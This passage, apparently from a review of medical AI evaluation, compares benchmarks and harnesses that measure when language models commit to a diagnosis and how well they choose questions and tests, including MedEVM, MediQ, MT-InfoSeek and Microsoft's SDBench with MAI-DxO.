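Changing the instructions had limited effect. When the prompt stated a limit of eight actions, the smaller models mostly answered on the eighth, and when the limit was doubled, they moved to the sixteenth. They followed a written stopping rule partly or not at all. They stopped in line with their own judgements only when the *harness* (the prompts, tools and control code around a model) made them answer after five useless results in a row. With this change, every model answered more questions correctly when the tool had failed.

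### A harness that asks for evidence

Feng and colleagues built EVD-HARNESS, which decides when a diagnosis is ready without using the annotated sufficiency point. At each turn, it searches a reference library compiled from other case reports for findings that distinguish similar diseases. The model then proposes a diagnosis or waits. A second call to the same model reviews any proposed diagnosis. This review must quote patient evidence that favours the diagnosis over the alternatives and indicate whether anything important is missing. Control code checks that each quotation matches the record word for word, and submits the diagnosis only if the review approved it.

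The results below are percentages without and with the harness, with unanswered cases counted as errors:

| Model | Accuracy | Early answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9 → 75.6 | 50.2 → 14.9 | 2.7 → 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9 → 68.4 | 22.3 → 17.8 | 39.3 → 1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 → 62.9 | 36.0 → 14.4 | 16.4 → 6.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.2 → 78.0 | 49.6 → 20.4 | 5.3 → 2.9 |
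| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2 → 85.3 | 11.3 → 10.9 | 59.8 → 8.4 |

The full harness raised the accuracy of the five models by 12.0 to 51.1 points. The largest gain, for Claude Opus 4.8, came mostly from getting the model to answer at all. On a sample of 200 cases, the researchers showed Opus only its last two actions and changed the response format and control code, without adding the library or the reviewer. Its accuracy rose from 37.5 to 75.0 per cent, and the full harness added only another 11.5 points. The same changes slightly lowered the accuracy of the other four models, so their gains came from the library and the reviewer. The library contributed more, since removing it lowered accuracy by 9.0 to 14.5 points, compared with 3.5 to 9.0 for the reviewer. Part of the improvement therefore reflects better medical knowledge rather than better timing.

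The reviewer can also be too strict. All five models did better without it on DiagnosisArena, where each question presents all its evidence at once. Qwen3.8-27B scored 57.1 per cent with the reviewer and 64.8 per cent without it. Unanswered questions counted as errors, so the reviewer was probably blocking right answers even though no more evidence was coming.

Timing rates also vary between runs of the same benchmark. Kimi-K2.6 answered early in 17.0 per cent of cases in the main test but in 49.6 per cent in the run without the harness. It is safer to use the rates to compare conditions within one experiment than to treat them as fixed traits of a model.

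### Whether the sufficiency point is in the right place

The timing scores depend on the sufficiency point, which language models chose. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 each marked a turn, and Feng and colleagues kept only cases in which all three marked the same one. A fourth model then had to confirm the choice three times. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds checked 200 cases and, by majority vote, judged the chosen turn accurate in 94 per cent of them. Their own placements typically differed by about one turn.

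Requiring unanimity makes the labels more reliable, but it probably favours cases with one unmistakable finding, such as a biopsy result. When doubt fades gradually, there may be no single correct turn at which to answer. Many of Qwen3.8-27B's early answers were only one or two turns early, and counting those as on time reduces its early answers from 36.6 to 21.0 per cent of cases. The same allowance reduces Qwen3-8B's only from 99.1 to 96.0 per cent.

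*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which psychiatrists marked the sufficiency point. Two of them read 1,048 notes from a Romanian hospital, each divided into three to five sections, and chose the earliest section that supported a diagnosis. When both thought a case could be diagnosed, they chose the same section 94.1 per cent of the time. Nine models were tested, including three closed models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). When the prompt only asked for a diagnosis, most diagnoses came too early, and these were less accurate than the ones made on time.

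Early answering is therefore not just a product of machine-made labels or open-weight models. Handler and colleagues also found unsupported answers in closed models, though their test did not involve staged evidence. But the prompt in the psychiatric study did not mention waiting, so some models may have been following the instructions. When another prompt told them to ask for more information or abstain if necessary, they diagnosed prematurely less often but missed many more diagnoses. Giving Gemini more time to think improved its diagnoses but did not resolve this trade-off.

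Under a different definition, the sufficiency point comes much earlier. In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) trained a small model to diagnose patients from their conversations with ambulance crews. They marked the earliest turn from which the model was right in at least three-quarters of its attempts and stayed right to the end. On average, this turn came 22.5 per cent of the way through a conversation, compared with about 83 per cent of the way through a MedEVM case. The cases differ, but so do the definitions, since Ge and colleagues mark when the diagnosis becomes predictable and Feng and colleagues mark when the last rival diagnosis is ruled out.

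Newer closed models did well in the ambulance test, where they could revise their answers. With thinking mode off, Claude Opus 5's first diagnosis was right in 82.8 per cent of 60 simulated emergencies, and its final diagnosis, from the full conversation, was right in 80.0 per cent. GPT-6 Sol's figures were 75.0 and 81.1 per cent, so neither model lost much by answering early. A clinician who read the same transcripts in stages was right 68.3 per cent of the time at first and 90.0 per cent at the end. One clinician can't represent the profession, but the result fits normal practice, in which doctors make a tentative early diagnosis if they can change it later.

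How often a model stops too early depends as much on the task as on the model. *The Model Knows When to Stop* (2026) tested models on long documents in which a known passage contained the answer. When asked whether it could stop reading, Qwen3-14B stopped too early 5.2 per cent of the time. In MedEVM, where a model has to notice when nine rival diagnoses have been ruled out, Qwen3-14B answered early in 78.6 per cent of cases. That is much harder than noticing that a single passage contains the answer.

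### Putting a price on commitment

*TCM-DiagCommit* scores commitment without using a sufficiency point. It sums the penalties listed earlier for wrong diagnoses (5), deferrals (1) and further stages of evidence (0.25). The benchmark has 1,834 cases and 148 possible syndromes. In the main test of commitment, models choose from twenty similar syndromes as each case unfolds in three stages.

Even with the whole record, five models from Chinese developers got the diagnosis right with their first choice in only 24.7 to 30.3 per cent of the 915 test cases. When they had the option to see more evidence, defer or abstain instead, they still committed to a diagnosis in 84.0 to 97.3 per cent of cases, and about three-quarters of those diagnoses were wrong. Their average penalties ranged from 3.61 to 4.06 per case, whereas deferring every case at the first stage would have resulted in a penalty of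 1.00 per case.

Under these penalties, a model should commit to a diagnosis only when its probability of being right, p, is above 0.8, because committing carries an average penalty of 5 × (1 − p) and deferring carries a penalty of 1. These models were right about a quarter of the time, so they should have deferred most cases. Better timing would have helped much less than deferring more often, because only 58 to 81 of the 915 cases involved a model committing to a wrong syndrome after naming the right one from the same full evidence in a separate test.

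The result depends on the penalties, which the paper's description of the prompt doesn't include, so the models may not have been told that the penalty for deferring was low. If the penalty for a wrong diagnosis were 1.33 instead of 5, a model that was right a quarter of the time would do equally well by committing or deferring. The benchmark also treats any commitment before the third stage as premature, even if the patient's history already establishes the diagnosis.

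A penalty score and a sufficiency point can lead to opposite judgements of the same answer. Suppose a model is 90 per cent sure after the second stage, and the third would raise that to 93 per cent. Answering now has an expected penalty of 0.50, while waiting has an expected penalty of 0.60, made up of 0.25 for the extra stage and 0.35 for the remaining risk of error. Answering now is therefore better by the penalty score, but under the MedEVM definition the answer is premature if even one rival is still possible.

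## Choosing what to ask next

Staged-release tests such as MedEVM give the model the next fact regardless of what it does. A model that has to request its evidence can also fail by requesting the wrong thing, and its final answer may not show this. Evaluators therefore also need a way to judge the requests.

### Measuring a question

One measure comes from information theory. *Entropy*, H, describes how uncertain it is which candidate is true. It is calculated from each candidate's probability p:

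H = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all candidates)

The unit is the bit. Eight equally likely candidates have an entropy of 3 bits, and three yes-or-no questions that each halve the list will find the right one. The *expected information gain* of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the reply:

gain = H now − (sum of P(reply) × H after that reply)

Suppose a question splits the eight candidates four and four. Either reply leaves four candidates, which is 2 bits of entropy, so the gain is 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no question can yield. A question that isolates one candidate ("Is it number 3?") has a 1 in 8 chance of ending the search. Otherwise it leaves seven candidates, or 2.81 bits. The average remaining entropy is 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, so the gain is about 0.54 bits.

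The gain is an average, and a particular reply can increase uncertainty. In the earlier example with hypotheses A, B and C, the entropy after finding 1 is 0.98 bits. If finding 2 appears, the entropy rises to 1.18 bits, because the favourite has lost its lead and no other hypothesis has become as likely as the favourite was. If finding 2 is absent, the entropy falls to 0.63 bits. The expected gain from checking for finding 2 is 0.24 bits.

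Information gain also differs from the value of information. A test that separates two diseases with the same treatment may have a high gain but no value, since it can't change the decision. Information gain ignores prices too, which matter once the questions include laboratory tests.

### Right answers without questions

A simple way to test a model's ability to ask questions is to hide most of the information in an exam question and see whether the model asks for it. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) does this with MedQA and a set of 140 dermatology cases. The model sees the patient's age, sex and main complaint, the question, and the answer options. On each turn, it either answers or asks a simulated patient a question, and the patient can reply only with facts from the record.

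GPT-3.5 got 55.8 per cent of the MedQA questions right with the complete record and 45.6 per cent with only the opening information. When the researchers invited it to ask questions, its score fell to 42.2 per cent. Across the four models they tested, the invitation lowered accuracy by an average of 11.3 per cent in relative terms, and in most cases the models asked no questions.

The questions that GPT-3.5 did ask were useful, but the conversation format made the answers harder to use. Many questions were repeats or had no answer in the record. When the researchers removed the repeats and rewrote the dialogue as a paragraph, accuracy rose by 5.7 points, to slightly above the score without questions. A more elaborate version rated its confidence, with written reasons, before deciding whether to ask. It did 22.3 per cent better than simply inviting the model to ask questions, but closed only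 about half the performance gap between having the opening information and having the complete record.

These models are now old, but MediQ lets a model score well without asking any questions, and newer models make this problem worse. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, gave the open model Qwen3-30B only the opening information from MediQ's cases and made it answer immediately. It was right in roughly 60 to 70 per cent of cases, which is at least two-thirds of the 86 to 91 per cent it scored with the full record.

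Some of this is legitimate inference, since a patient's age and complaint do make some diagnoses more likely. Hints in the options or exposure to the questions in training may also help, as in MINT. Even GPT-3.5 got 36.7 per cent right in the original study with no patient information, when guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. A correct final answer in MediQ is therefore weak evidence that a model asked good questions.

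Huang and colleagues address this by varying the target while keeping the opening the same. If three patients have identical openings but different diseases, a model that relies on the opening will give all three the same diagnosis and be right about only one.

### Knowing exactly what is missing

Evaluators can build such sets of cases only if they know which facts the opening leaves out. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) identifies these facts by treating each problem as a *constraint satisfaction problem*. Such a problem consists of variables, rules that connect them, the values already known and a target variable to work out. It is *underspecified* if the rules and known values allow more than one value for the target. In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The missing value is the number she started with.

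Each underspecified QuestBench problem lacks just one necessary fact, and the model must pick from a list the question that would supply it. The best models of 2024 and early 2025 chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time in school mathematics, but the top scores were 49.9 per cent in logic and 47.3 per cent in planning. When the researchers counted only the logic problems that a model could solve with the missing fact restored, its score for choosing the question changed by about one point at most, so inability to solve the problems does not explain the low logic scores.

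AR-Bench, introduced in *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (2025), uses puzzles and number games that require repeated questioning, but it only partly specifies which questions a model should ask. MT-InfoSeek, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, extends QuestBench's exact approach to problems with several missing facts. It has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge, about two-thirds in mathematics. Varying the target turns these into 9,006 tasks.

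The benchmark measures how much is missing by the size of the smallest set of facts that would settle the target, whatever those facts turn out to be. A small logic problem from the paper has two unknown facts, X1 and X2, and three possible answers:

| X1 | X2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | True or false | 1 |
| False | True | 2 |
| False | False | 3 |

Neither fact alone is enough in every case, so the smallest sufficient set is X1 and X2, and the problem counts as missing two facts. Two is the worst case, because if X1 turns out to be true, the answer is 1 and X2 no longer matters.

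Information gain shows which fact to ask for first. If all four combinations of true and false are equally likely, answer 1 has a probability of 0.5 and the other two have 0.25 each, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. Asking about X1 identifies the answer half the time and otherwise leaves two equally likely answers, so its gain is 1 bit. Asking about X2 always leaves two equally likely answers, so its gain is 0.5 bits. Starting with X1 takes an average of 1.5 questions, while starting with X2 always takes two.

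The problem yields three tasks, one for each answer, all with the same opening. Suppose a model asks about X1, learns that it is false and immediately answers 2. It will be right in one of the two remaining tasks, but only by luck. Huang and colleagues therefore record both accuracy and *final sufficiency*, which is whether the facts a model obtained leave only one possible answer.

### Noticing, naming and asking

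MT-InfoSeek tests three abilities separately. In the first test, the model estimates how many facts are missing without asking for any. In the second, it names the smallest sufficient set of facts. In the third, it asks for one fact per turn and decides when to answer.

Models classified only 0.6 per cent of the underspecified logic problems as complete, but they were poor at judging how many facts were missing. GPT-5 gave the right number in 93.5 per cent of problems with one missing fact, 50.0 per cent with two and 25.5 per cent with three. When two facts were missing, models underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

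The prompt's wording may explain some of these underestimates. The prompt asks for the minimum number of additional facts needed for a definite answer. In the small example, a model could reasonably reply "one", because X1 alone is enough if it is true, but the scoring requires the worst-case number, which is two.

Naming the missing facts was harder still. When models weren't told how many facts were missing, none found the exact set in more than 40 per cent of logic problems with two missing facts or 20 per cent of those with three. Telling them the number helped only modestly. The scoring is strict, since most of these problems have several smallest sets and only one counts as correct.

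The sequential test gives a different picture. For the logic and gene problems, the informant is a program that picks the valid reply that leaves the most answers open, so a model can't rely on helpful replies. In the gene problems below, the model has to work out which stable state a network of genes will reach. All figures except the number of questions are percentages of tasks:

| Model | Logic, three facts missing: had enough | Right answer | Questions asked | Kept asking after having enough | Genes, four facts missing: had enough |
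|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5 | 97.3 | 4.7 | 81.5 | 62.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3 | 95.3 | 5.1 | 81.5 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8 | 93.5 | 5.5 | 79.0 | 38.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5 | 67.5 | 2.8 | 27.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.0 | 69.8 | 3.2 | 29.0 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5 | 61.8 | 3.7 | 23.3 | 20.0 |

The logic tasks have yes-or-no answers, so a model without enough evidence still has an even chance of being right. Qwen3-30B had enough evidence in 27.5 per cent of tasks. Guessing correctly in half of the rest would bring its accuracy to 63.8 per cent, close to the actual 61.8. The same calculation predicts the accuracy of every model in the table to within three points. Varying the target therefore limits guesses to chance accuracy but doesn't eliminate lucky answers. Accuracy also understates the differences between models. GPT-5 leads Qwen3-30B by 36 points on accuracy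 but by 68 on how often it had enough evidence.

GPT-5 succeeded without being able to plan its questions in advance. When three facts were missing, it named the exact set in only 17.5 per cent of problems, but it obtained enough evidence in 95.5 per cent of tasks because it kept asking. In 81.5 per cent of tasks it asked for more after it had enough, a behaviour called delayed commitment. The benchmark allows up to ten questions and does not penalise unnecessary ones.

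Gemini 3 Flash had the opposite strengths. When one fact was missing and it was told to choose exactly one, it identified the right fact 78.0 per cent of the time, compared with 58.5 per cent for GPT-5. But when three facts were missing, it stopped after an average of 2.8 questions and usually lacked the evidence for its answer.

The ranking also depends heavily on the subject. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers ran in fewer settings, had enough evidence in only 38.0 per cent of the hardest logic tasks. In the hardest gene tasks, it had enough in 90.6 per cent, far ahead of GPT-5. A model's score on one kind of problem is therefore a poor guide to how well it will ask questions in another.

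### Batches, bad starts and early stops

Huang and colleagues also fixed the total number of questions and compared asking them in one batch with spreading them over several turns. On the logic and gene problems, models were usually more likely to get enough information when they could read each reply before asking again. For example, if one fact determines which of two others matters, a model asking one question at a time needs only two questions, but a batch needs all three to guarantee enough information.

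Asking questions over several turns also gives a model more chances to stop too soon. In the mathematics problems, limiting models to one question per turn often led them to guess before they had all the numbers. Even when the harder problems were missing only one number, Qwen3-30B asked for it less than half the time.

In a separate test of early stopping, researchers gave models logic problems with three missing facts, rejected any answer given before the third question, and told the model to ask again. The share of tasks in which Qwen3-30B obtained enough evidence rose from 27.5 to 53.2 per cent, so stopping early had caused many of its failures. GPT-5-mini, which rarely stopped that early, improved by only 2.9 points, which could be due to chance. Telling a model to continue also hints that its evidence is incomplete, and both Qwen models in the experiment went on to ask more questions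 than the rule required.

A poor first question often did little harm. Huang and colleagues compared conversations in which the model's first question asked for a needed fact with those in which its second question was the first to do so. On logic problems with two or three missing facts, the difference in final sufficiency was within 5 points for 12 of 14 models and within 10 for all 14. The comparison excludes conversations in which neither question asked for a needed fact, so it shows that models can recover but not how often they do. A wasted question also does less harm when there is no penalty for asking.

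### Order in clinical pathways

In medicine, one answer often determines what to ask next. In an example from Huang and colleagues' project page, a patient has arm pain. If the pain is worst in the hand, the doctor should next ask whether the fingers change colour in the cold. If it is worst in the forearm, the doctor should ask about redness.

The medical part of MT-InfoSeek uses 59 such decision trees, taken from clinical guidelines and textbooks. The researchers hide the last one to four findings on a path and add irrelevant questions from other trees. They give the model the possible questions and recommendations but not the tree. The informant here is a language model, and a manual check of 200 of its replies found clear mismatches in 7 per cent.

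When three findings were missing, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 82.0 per cent if it obtained all three in the tree's order and 61.7 per cent if it obtained all three in a different order. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 69.6 and 50.0 per cent. Each percentage is based on 23 to 61 conversations.

Huang and colleagues conclude that asking in the wrong order lowers accuracy even when a model eventually has every fact. But they did not assign the order of questions, and a model that knows the right pathway is more likely both to follow it and to know which recommendation it leads to. Medical knowledge could therefore explain part of the difference in accuracy.

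An open-book version supports this explanation. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini all 59 trees, its overall accuracy with three findings missing rose from 55.7 to 88.4 per cent, and the gap between right and wrong order shrank from 20 points to under 5. But the model obtained every finding in the wrong order in only 15 conversations, so the remaining gap is uncertain. The shuffling experiment by Feng and colleagues is better evidence that order can change the outcome, because they controlled the order.

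### Using the answers

Even good questions don't guarantee a right answer. MT-InfoSeek tests this with the game of 20 questions, where a model must identify a hidden animal, place, food or object. The game has no fixed list of missing facts, so the researchers estimate each question's information gain from a pool of 405 candidates. They divide the gain by the entropy remaining at that point, which makes early and late questions comparable. As a check, one person compared 200 pairs of questions without seeing their scores and preferred the question with the higher gain 76.5 per cent of the time.

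GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini asked almost equally informative questions when GPT-5-mini was answering. On average, each question was expected to remove about 20 per cent of the remaining uncertainty. But GPT-5 identified 54.1 per cent of the 111 targets, while GPT-5-mini identified 42.3 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash identified 47.7 per cent, although its questions were less informative than GPT-5-mini's.

Huang and colleagues isolated the final step by giving several models the same completed dialogues and asking each to name the target. Stronger models were right more often. Some failures in the game therefore come from poor use of the evidence, and better questions alone would not fix them.

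Models made most of their progress in the early turns, when broad questions could rule out whole categories. Later questions often failed to separate the few similar candidates that remained. In one game, Qwen3-4B narrowed the target to something like a bear, then returned to candidates the replies had already ruled out and guessed wrong.

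## Simulated patient work-ups with questions, tests and costs

In the tests by Huang and colleagues, extra questions carried no penalty, so a model that planned badly could still succeed by asking more. In a hospital, an extra scan costs money and may delay treatment. SDBench, the benchmark that Nori and colleagues built at Microsoft, therefore puts a price on the whole work-up, the series of questions and tests that leads to a diagnosis. They described it in a 2025 preprint and then, with newer models and a second set of patients, in *Science* in October 2026.

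### From a short opening to a diagnosis

The cases come from conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital in which an expert reasons through a puzzling case before a pathologist gives the answer. The New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) publishes them, and Nori and colleagues used 304 consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025. A published case runs to several pages, but the tested model or doctor starts with only two or three sentences. One opening describes a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, which antimicrobial drugs had not relieved.

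The model can then ask about the patient's history or physical examination, order tests, or give a diagnosis. The diagnosis cannot be changed and ends the case.

The informant, which the researchers call the gatekeeper, is o4-mini, a small OpenAI model. It has the full case file, including the diagnosis, and follows rules that doctors wrote. It refuses vague requests, so the model being tested has to order a complete blood count rather than "blood work". The gatekeeper reports results without interpreting them, and it withholds any finding that would alone settle the diagnosis until the tested model orders the exact test.

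A second model, o3, scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the published one. A score of 4 means that the main disease is right but a detail is missing or slightly wrong, and a score of 3 means that the error would change the patient's care. Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct.

The cost estimate covers doctor visits and tests. Any run of consecutive questions counts as one visit and costs $300. The visit ends when the model orders a test, so asking more questions afterwards costs another $300. A language model translates each test order into US billing codes, and the program looks up the codes in a large American health system's 2023 price list. This worked for over 98 per cent of tests, and a language model estimated the remaining prices.

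### When the record has no result

A published case contains only the tests that the patient's doctors ran and chose to report. In early trials, the gatekeeper answered "Not Available" to any other request. That answer discouraged reasonable lines of investigation that the original doctors had not followed, and also gave clues.

A small invented example shows how. Suppose diseases A and B are equally likely. Published cases of A include a certain test 90 per cent of the time, because doctors use it to confirm A, but only 30 per cent of cases of B include it. If the reply is "Not Available", Bayes' rule lowers the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.125:

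(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125

The model has gained a lot of information about how someone wrote up the case, but none about the patient's body. To prevent this, the gatekeeper now generates a fictional result that fits the rest of the case, without indicating that it is fictional.

These synthetic findings can determine the diagnosis. The preprint includes a complete run on a case that the journal published the same day, so the case can't have been in the model's training data. The patient was a 63-year-old woman with shortness of breath, swelling and thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels. Microsoft's diagnostic system first suggested an immune disorder called IgG4-related disease. After a synthetic blood test came back normal, its leading diagnosis became Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain white blood cells build up in the tissues. The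 system then ordered a biopsy and X-rays of the legs. Both results were synthetic and typical of the disease. In the transcript, 12 of the 20 replies up to that point are labeled "synthetic".

The invented results were not necessarily unfair, since a real patient with the disease might well have had the same ones. But the gatekeeper had access to the diagnosis when it produced them. In real patients, biopsies sometimes miss the diseased tissue and blood tests give false positives. If synthetic results always agree with the right diagnosis, the last steps of a work-up become easier than they would be in a hospital.

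Synthetic replies can also affect the patient's history. When the system asked the woman about her medicines, the synthetic reply included desmopressin. When it asked why she took the drug, another synthetic reply included confirmed central diabetes insipidus, a hormone disorder that often accompanies Erdheim-Chester disease. The invented diagnosis was plausible because her real record included thirst and frequent urination, but it turned two vague symptoms into a strong clue.

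### Checking the gatekeeper and the judge

A panel of doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, both real and synthetic. They looked for hints, results from tests nobody had ordered, interpretations, and decisive findings that came too early. They flagged eight as possible problems but concluded after discussion that none had leaked the diagnosis.

With no leaks in 508 replies, the true rate is probably below about 0.6 per cent. The human doctors who took the test made about 14 requests per case, so even at 0.6 per cent, only about one case in twelve would contain a leak. The review is less reassuring about the accuracy of the synthetic results, because the patient never had those tests and there are no true results to compare them with.

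To check the judge, Microsoft's own doctors graded 112 diagnoses, 56 from the company's most accurate system and 56 from the human participants. They disagreed with the judge on five, and in four of these they thought it had been too strict. Nori and colleagues report the agreement as *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

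Kappa was lower for the system's diagnoses (0.70) than for the human ones (0.87), probably in part because most of the system's diagnoses were right. Two graders who each accepted 85 per cent of diagnoses at random would agree 74.5 per cent of the time, so a few disagreements would reduce kappa sharply. The judge is reliable enough to establish a 50-point gap between models and doctors, but its mistakes could account for a gap of two or three points.

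### Doctors and models in 2025

Nori and colleagues tested fifteen ordinary models with a simple prompt. The most accurate, o3, got 78.6 per cent of cases right and spent an average of $7,850 per case, while GPT-4o got 49.3 per cent right and spent an average of $2,745. More accurate models generally spent more. The researchers suggest that weaker models considered too few diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed the right one.

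The participants were 21 doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They used the same gatekeeper through a text chat and got 19.9 per cent of cases right at an average cost of $2,963. The best doctor got 41 per cent right.

The models worked on all 304 cases and the doctors only on the latest 56. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set, so the difference in cases does not explain the gap. The doctors' instructions may explain some of it. They could not use search engines, online medical references or language models, partly because a search could have led them to the published case. The researchers also asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each, a short time for a case that fills several journal pages.

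SDBench does not mark the point at which the evidence is sufficient for a diagnosis, so its scores can't separate premature diagnoses from other errors. A doctor who gave a wrong diagnosis after seven tests may have stopped too soon, ordered the wrong tests or not known the disease. Similarly, a high cost may mean that a model chose poor tests or that it kept testing after the evidence had settled the case.

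### One model in five roles

The preprint also introduced MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator), a harness that has a single language model play a panel of five doctors, each with a separate task.

Dr Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after every finding. Dr Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would best distinguish between them, which is close to maximising information gain. Dr Challenger looks for signs of anchoring, points out evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. Dr Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that would be just as useful and vetoes expensive ones that would add little. Dr Checklist makes sure test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

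After debating, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if its certainty is above a threshold, gives a diagnosis. In one version, a budget tracker estimates the cost of each order and the running total, and the panel can then cancel tests.

One case shows how this can save money. A patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal became intoxicated after drinking hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning and ordered expensive tests, including a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The work-up cost $3,431, and the diagnosis was wrong.

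With the harness, Dr Hypothesis pointed out in the first round that the timing suggested exposure to a toxin inside the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A test for toxic alcohols then showed raised acetone, which supported the right diagnosis. The work-up cost $795, including at least $300 for the visit. Asking about hand sanitizer replaced most of the testing, but the panel could ask only because it already suspected a toxin.

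The overall results with o3 were less dramatic:

| Version | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Without a budget, the harness raised accuracy by 3.3 points, or about 10 of the 304 cases, which was not statistically significant. It also lowered the cost by 40 per cent, which was significant. Combining the results of several panels produced a significant gain in accuracy but saved little money. Across the models tested, the harness raised accuracy by an average of 11 points, and it helped weaker models more.

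Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), says MAI-DxO was up to 85 per cent accurate, more than four times the doctors' rate, and more cost-effective than they were. No single row of the table supports both claims in full. The version that reached 85.5 per cent spent more than twice as much per case as the doctors. The version that spent less than they did reached 79.9 per cent, almost exactly four times their rate.

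In the table, removing the budget raises accuracy by 2.0 percentage points and cost by $2,339 per case, or about $117,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much harm a wrong diagnosis does. Unlike *TCM-DiagCommit*, SDBench sets no penalty for a wrong diagnosis, so its results can show which versions are both cheaper and more accurate than others, but not which of the three versions of MAI-DxO is best.

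Nori and colleagues read various cases in which MAI-DxO and o3 disagreed. They found that the harness often looked for evidence against its first idea and changed course, whereas o3 alone seemed to stick with its first idea. This explanation is plausible, but the preprint doesn't test it by removing one role at a time, the way Feng and colleagues removed the reviewer from their harness. The savings could come mostly from Dr Stewardship, or from a longer prompt that tells the model to limit its tests.

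A smaller experiment changed only how many requests the panel could make at once. MAI-DxO was right on 83.9 per cent of the 56 latest cases whether it requested several items per turn or only one. Requesting one at a time reduced the cost per case from $5,084 to $3,991, probably because some results made the next test unnecessary. The researchers kept the more expensive method for their main results because doctors normally order tests in groups to avoid repeated blood samples and waiting.

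### The 2026 results

For the *Science* version, the researchers added newer models, let some doctors look things up and included cases from hospital records. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, gives these results for the NEJM cases:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without reference material | about 22% | – |
| Doctors with reference material | about 36% | $4,725 |
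| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

Access to reference material substantially improved the doctors' results, so the 2025 comparison had understated what they could do. They were still far behind GPT-5 with a simple prompt. MAI-DxO led the doctors who could look things up by 47 points, but the harness accounts for only about 4 of them. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) likewise attributes much of the progress to better underlying models, and lists GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as the strongest models tested with MAI-DxO.

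As in the preprint, the harness had a larger effect on cost, reducing GPT-5's spending by 35 per cent. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that work-ups cost less with the harness than with human doctors. That is true of the version with a budget, which spent less than half as much as the doctors who used reference material. Without a budget, MAI-DxO spent about $700 more per case than those doctors.

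凤凰网 also describes a new example, a patient who had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders, ordered several tests and ended with a mixture of possible causes. With the harness, it linked the bleeding gums and lost teeth to the patient's earlier stomach-bypass surgery and low-fruit diet. It proposed scurvy and confirmed it with a blood test for vitamin C.

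The second set contains 325 emergency patients from MIMIC-IV, a large database of anonymous hospital records. MAI-DxO diagnosed about 80 per cent of these cases correctly, and the doctors about 47 per cent. The system did about as well as on the NEJM cases, but the doctors did much better than they had on those cases, even with reference material. The gap shrank from 47 percentage points to 33 on patients more like the ones doctors usually see.

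Outside researchers can now repeat much of this work. The project's website, *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues), provides the code, the prompts and five fully synthetic practice cases. Researchers can access the hospital cases if they complete training and accept a data agreement, but they need a licence from the journal for the NEJM cases.

### Which patients and which doctors

Critics of the preprint concentrated on its choice of cases. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asks whether the system had learned to recognise rare diseases but not common ones. Nori and colleagues accept the point. The NEJM set contains no healthy patients or patients with harmless complaints, so they could not measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses a disease the patient does not have.

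Besides affecting the false-alarm rate, the omission rewards excessive testing. Every NEJM case ends in a disease interesting enough to publish, so a model does well by assuming that something unusual is wrong and testing until it finds the cause. In general practice, the same habit would lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies. The hospital cases partly address this because they include common conditions, but the Reuters story describes them as emergency admissions, and people who need admission are rarely healthy.

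Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that the doctors had no textbooks, imaging resources or colleagues to consult, and that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions. The sample size is the weaker objection, since the doctors made 764 diagnoses in total and even the best scored far below o3. The *Science* version answered another part of the criticism by allowing reference material. But generalists would normally refer such patients to specialists, and 凤凰网 notes that the new comparison still included none.

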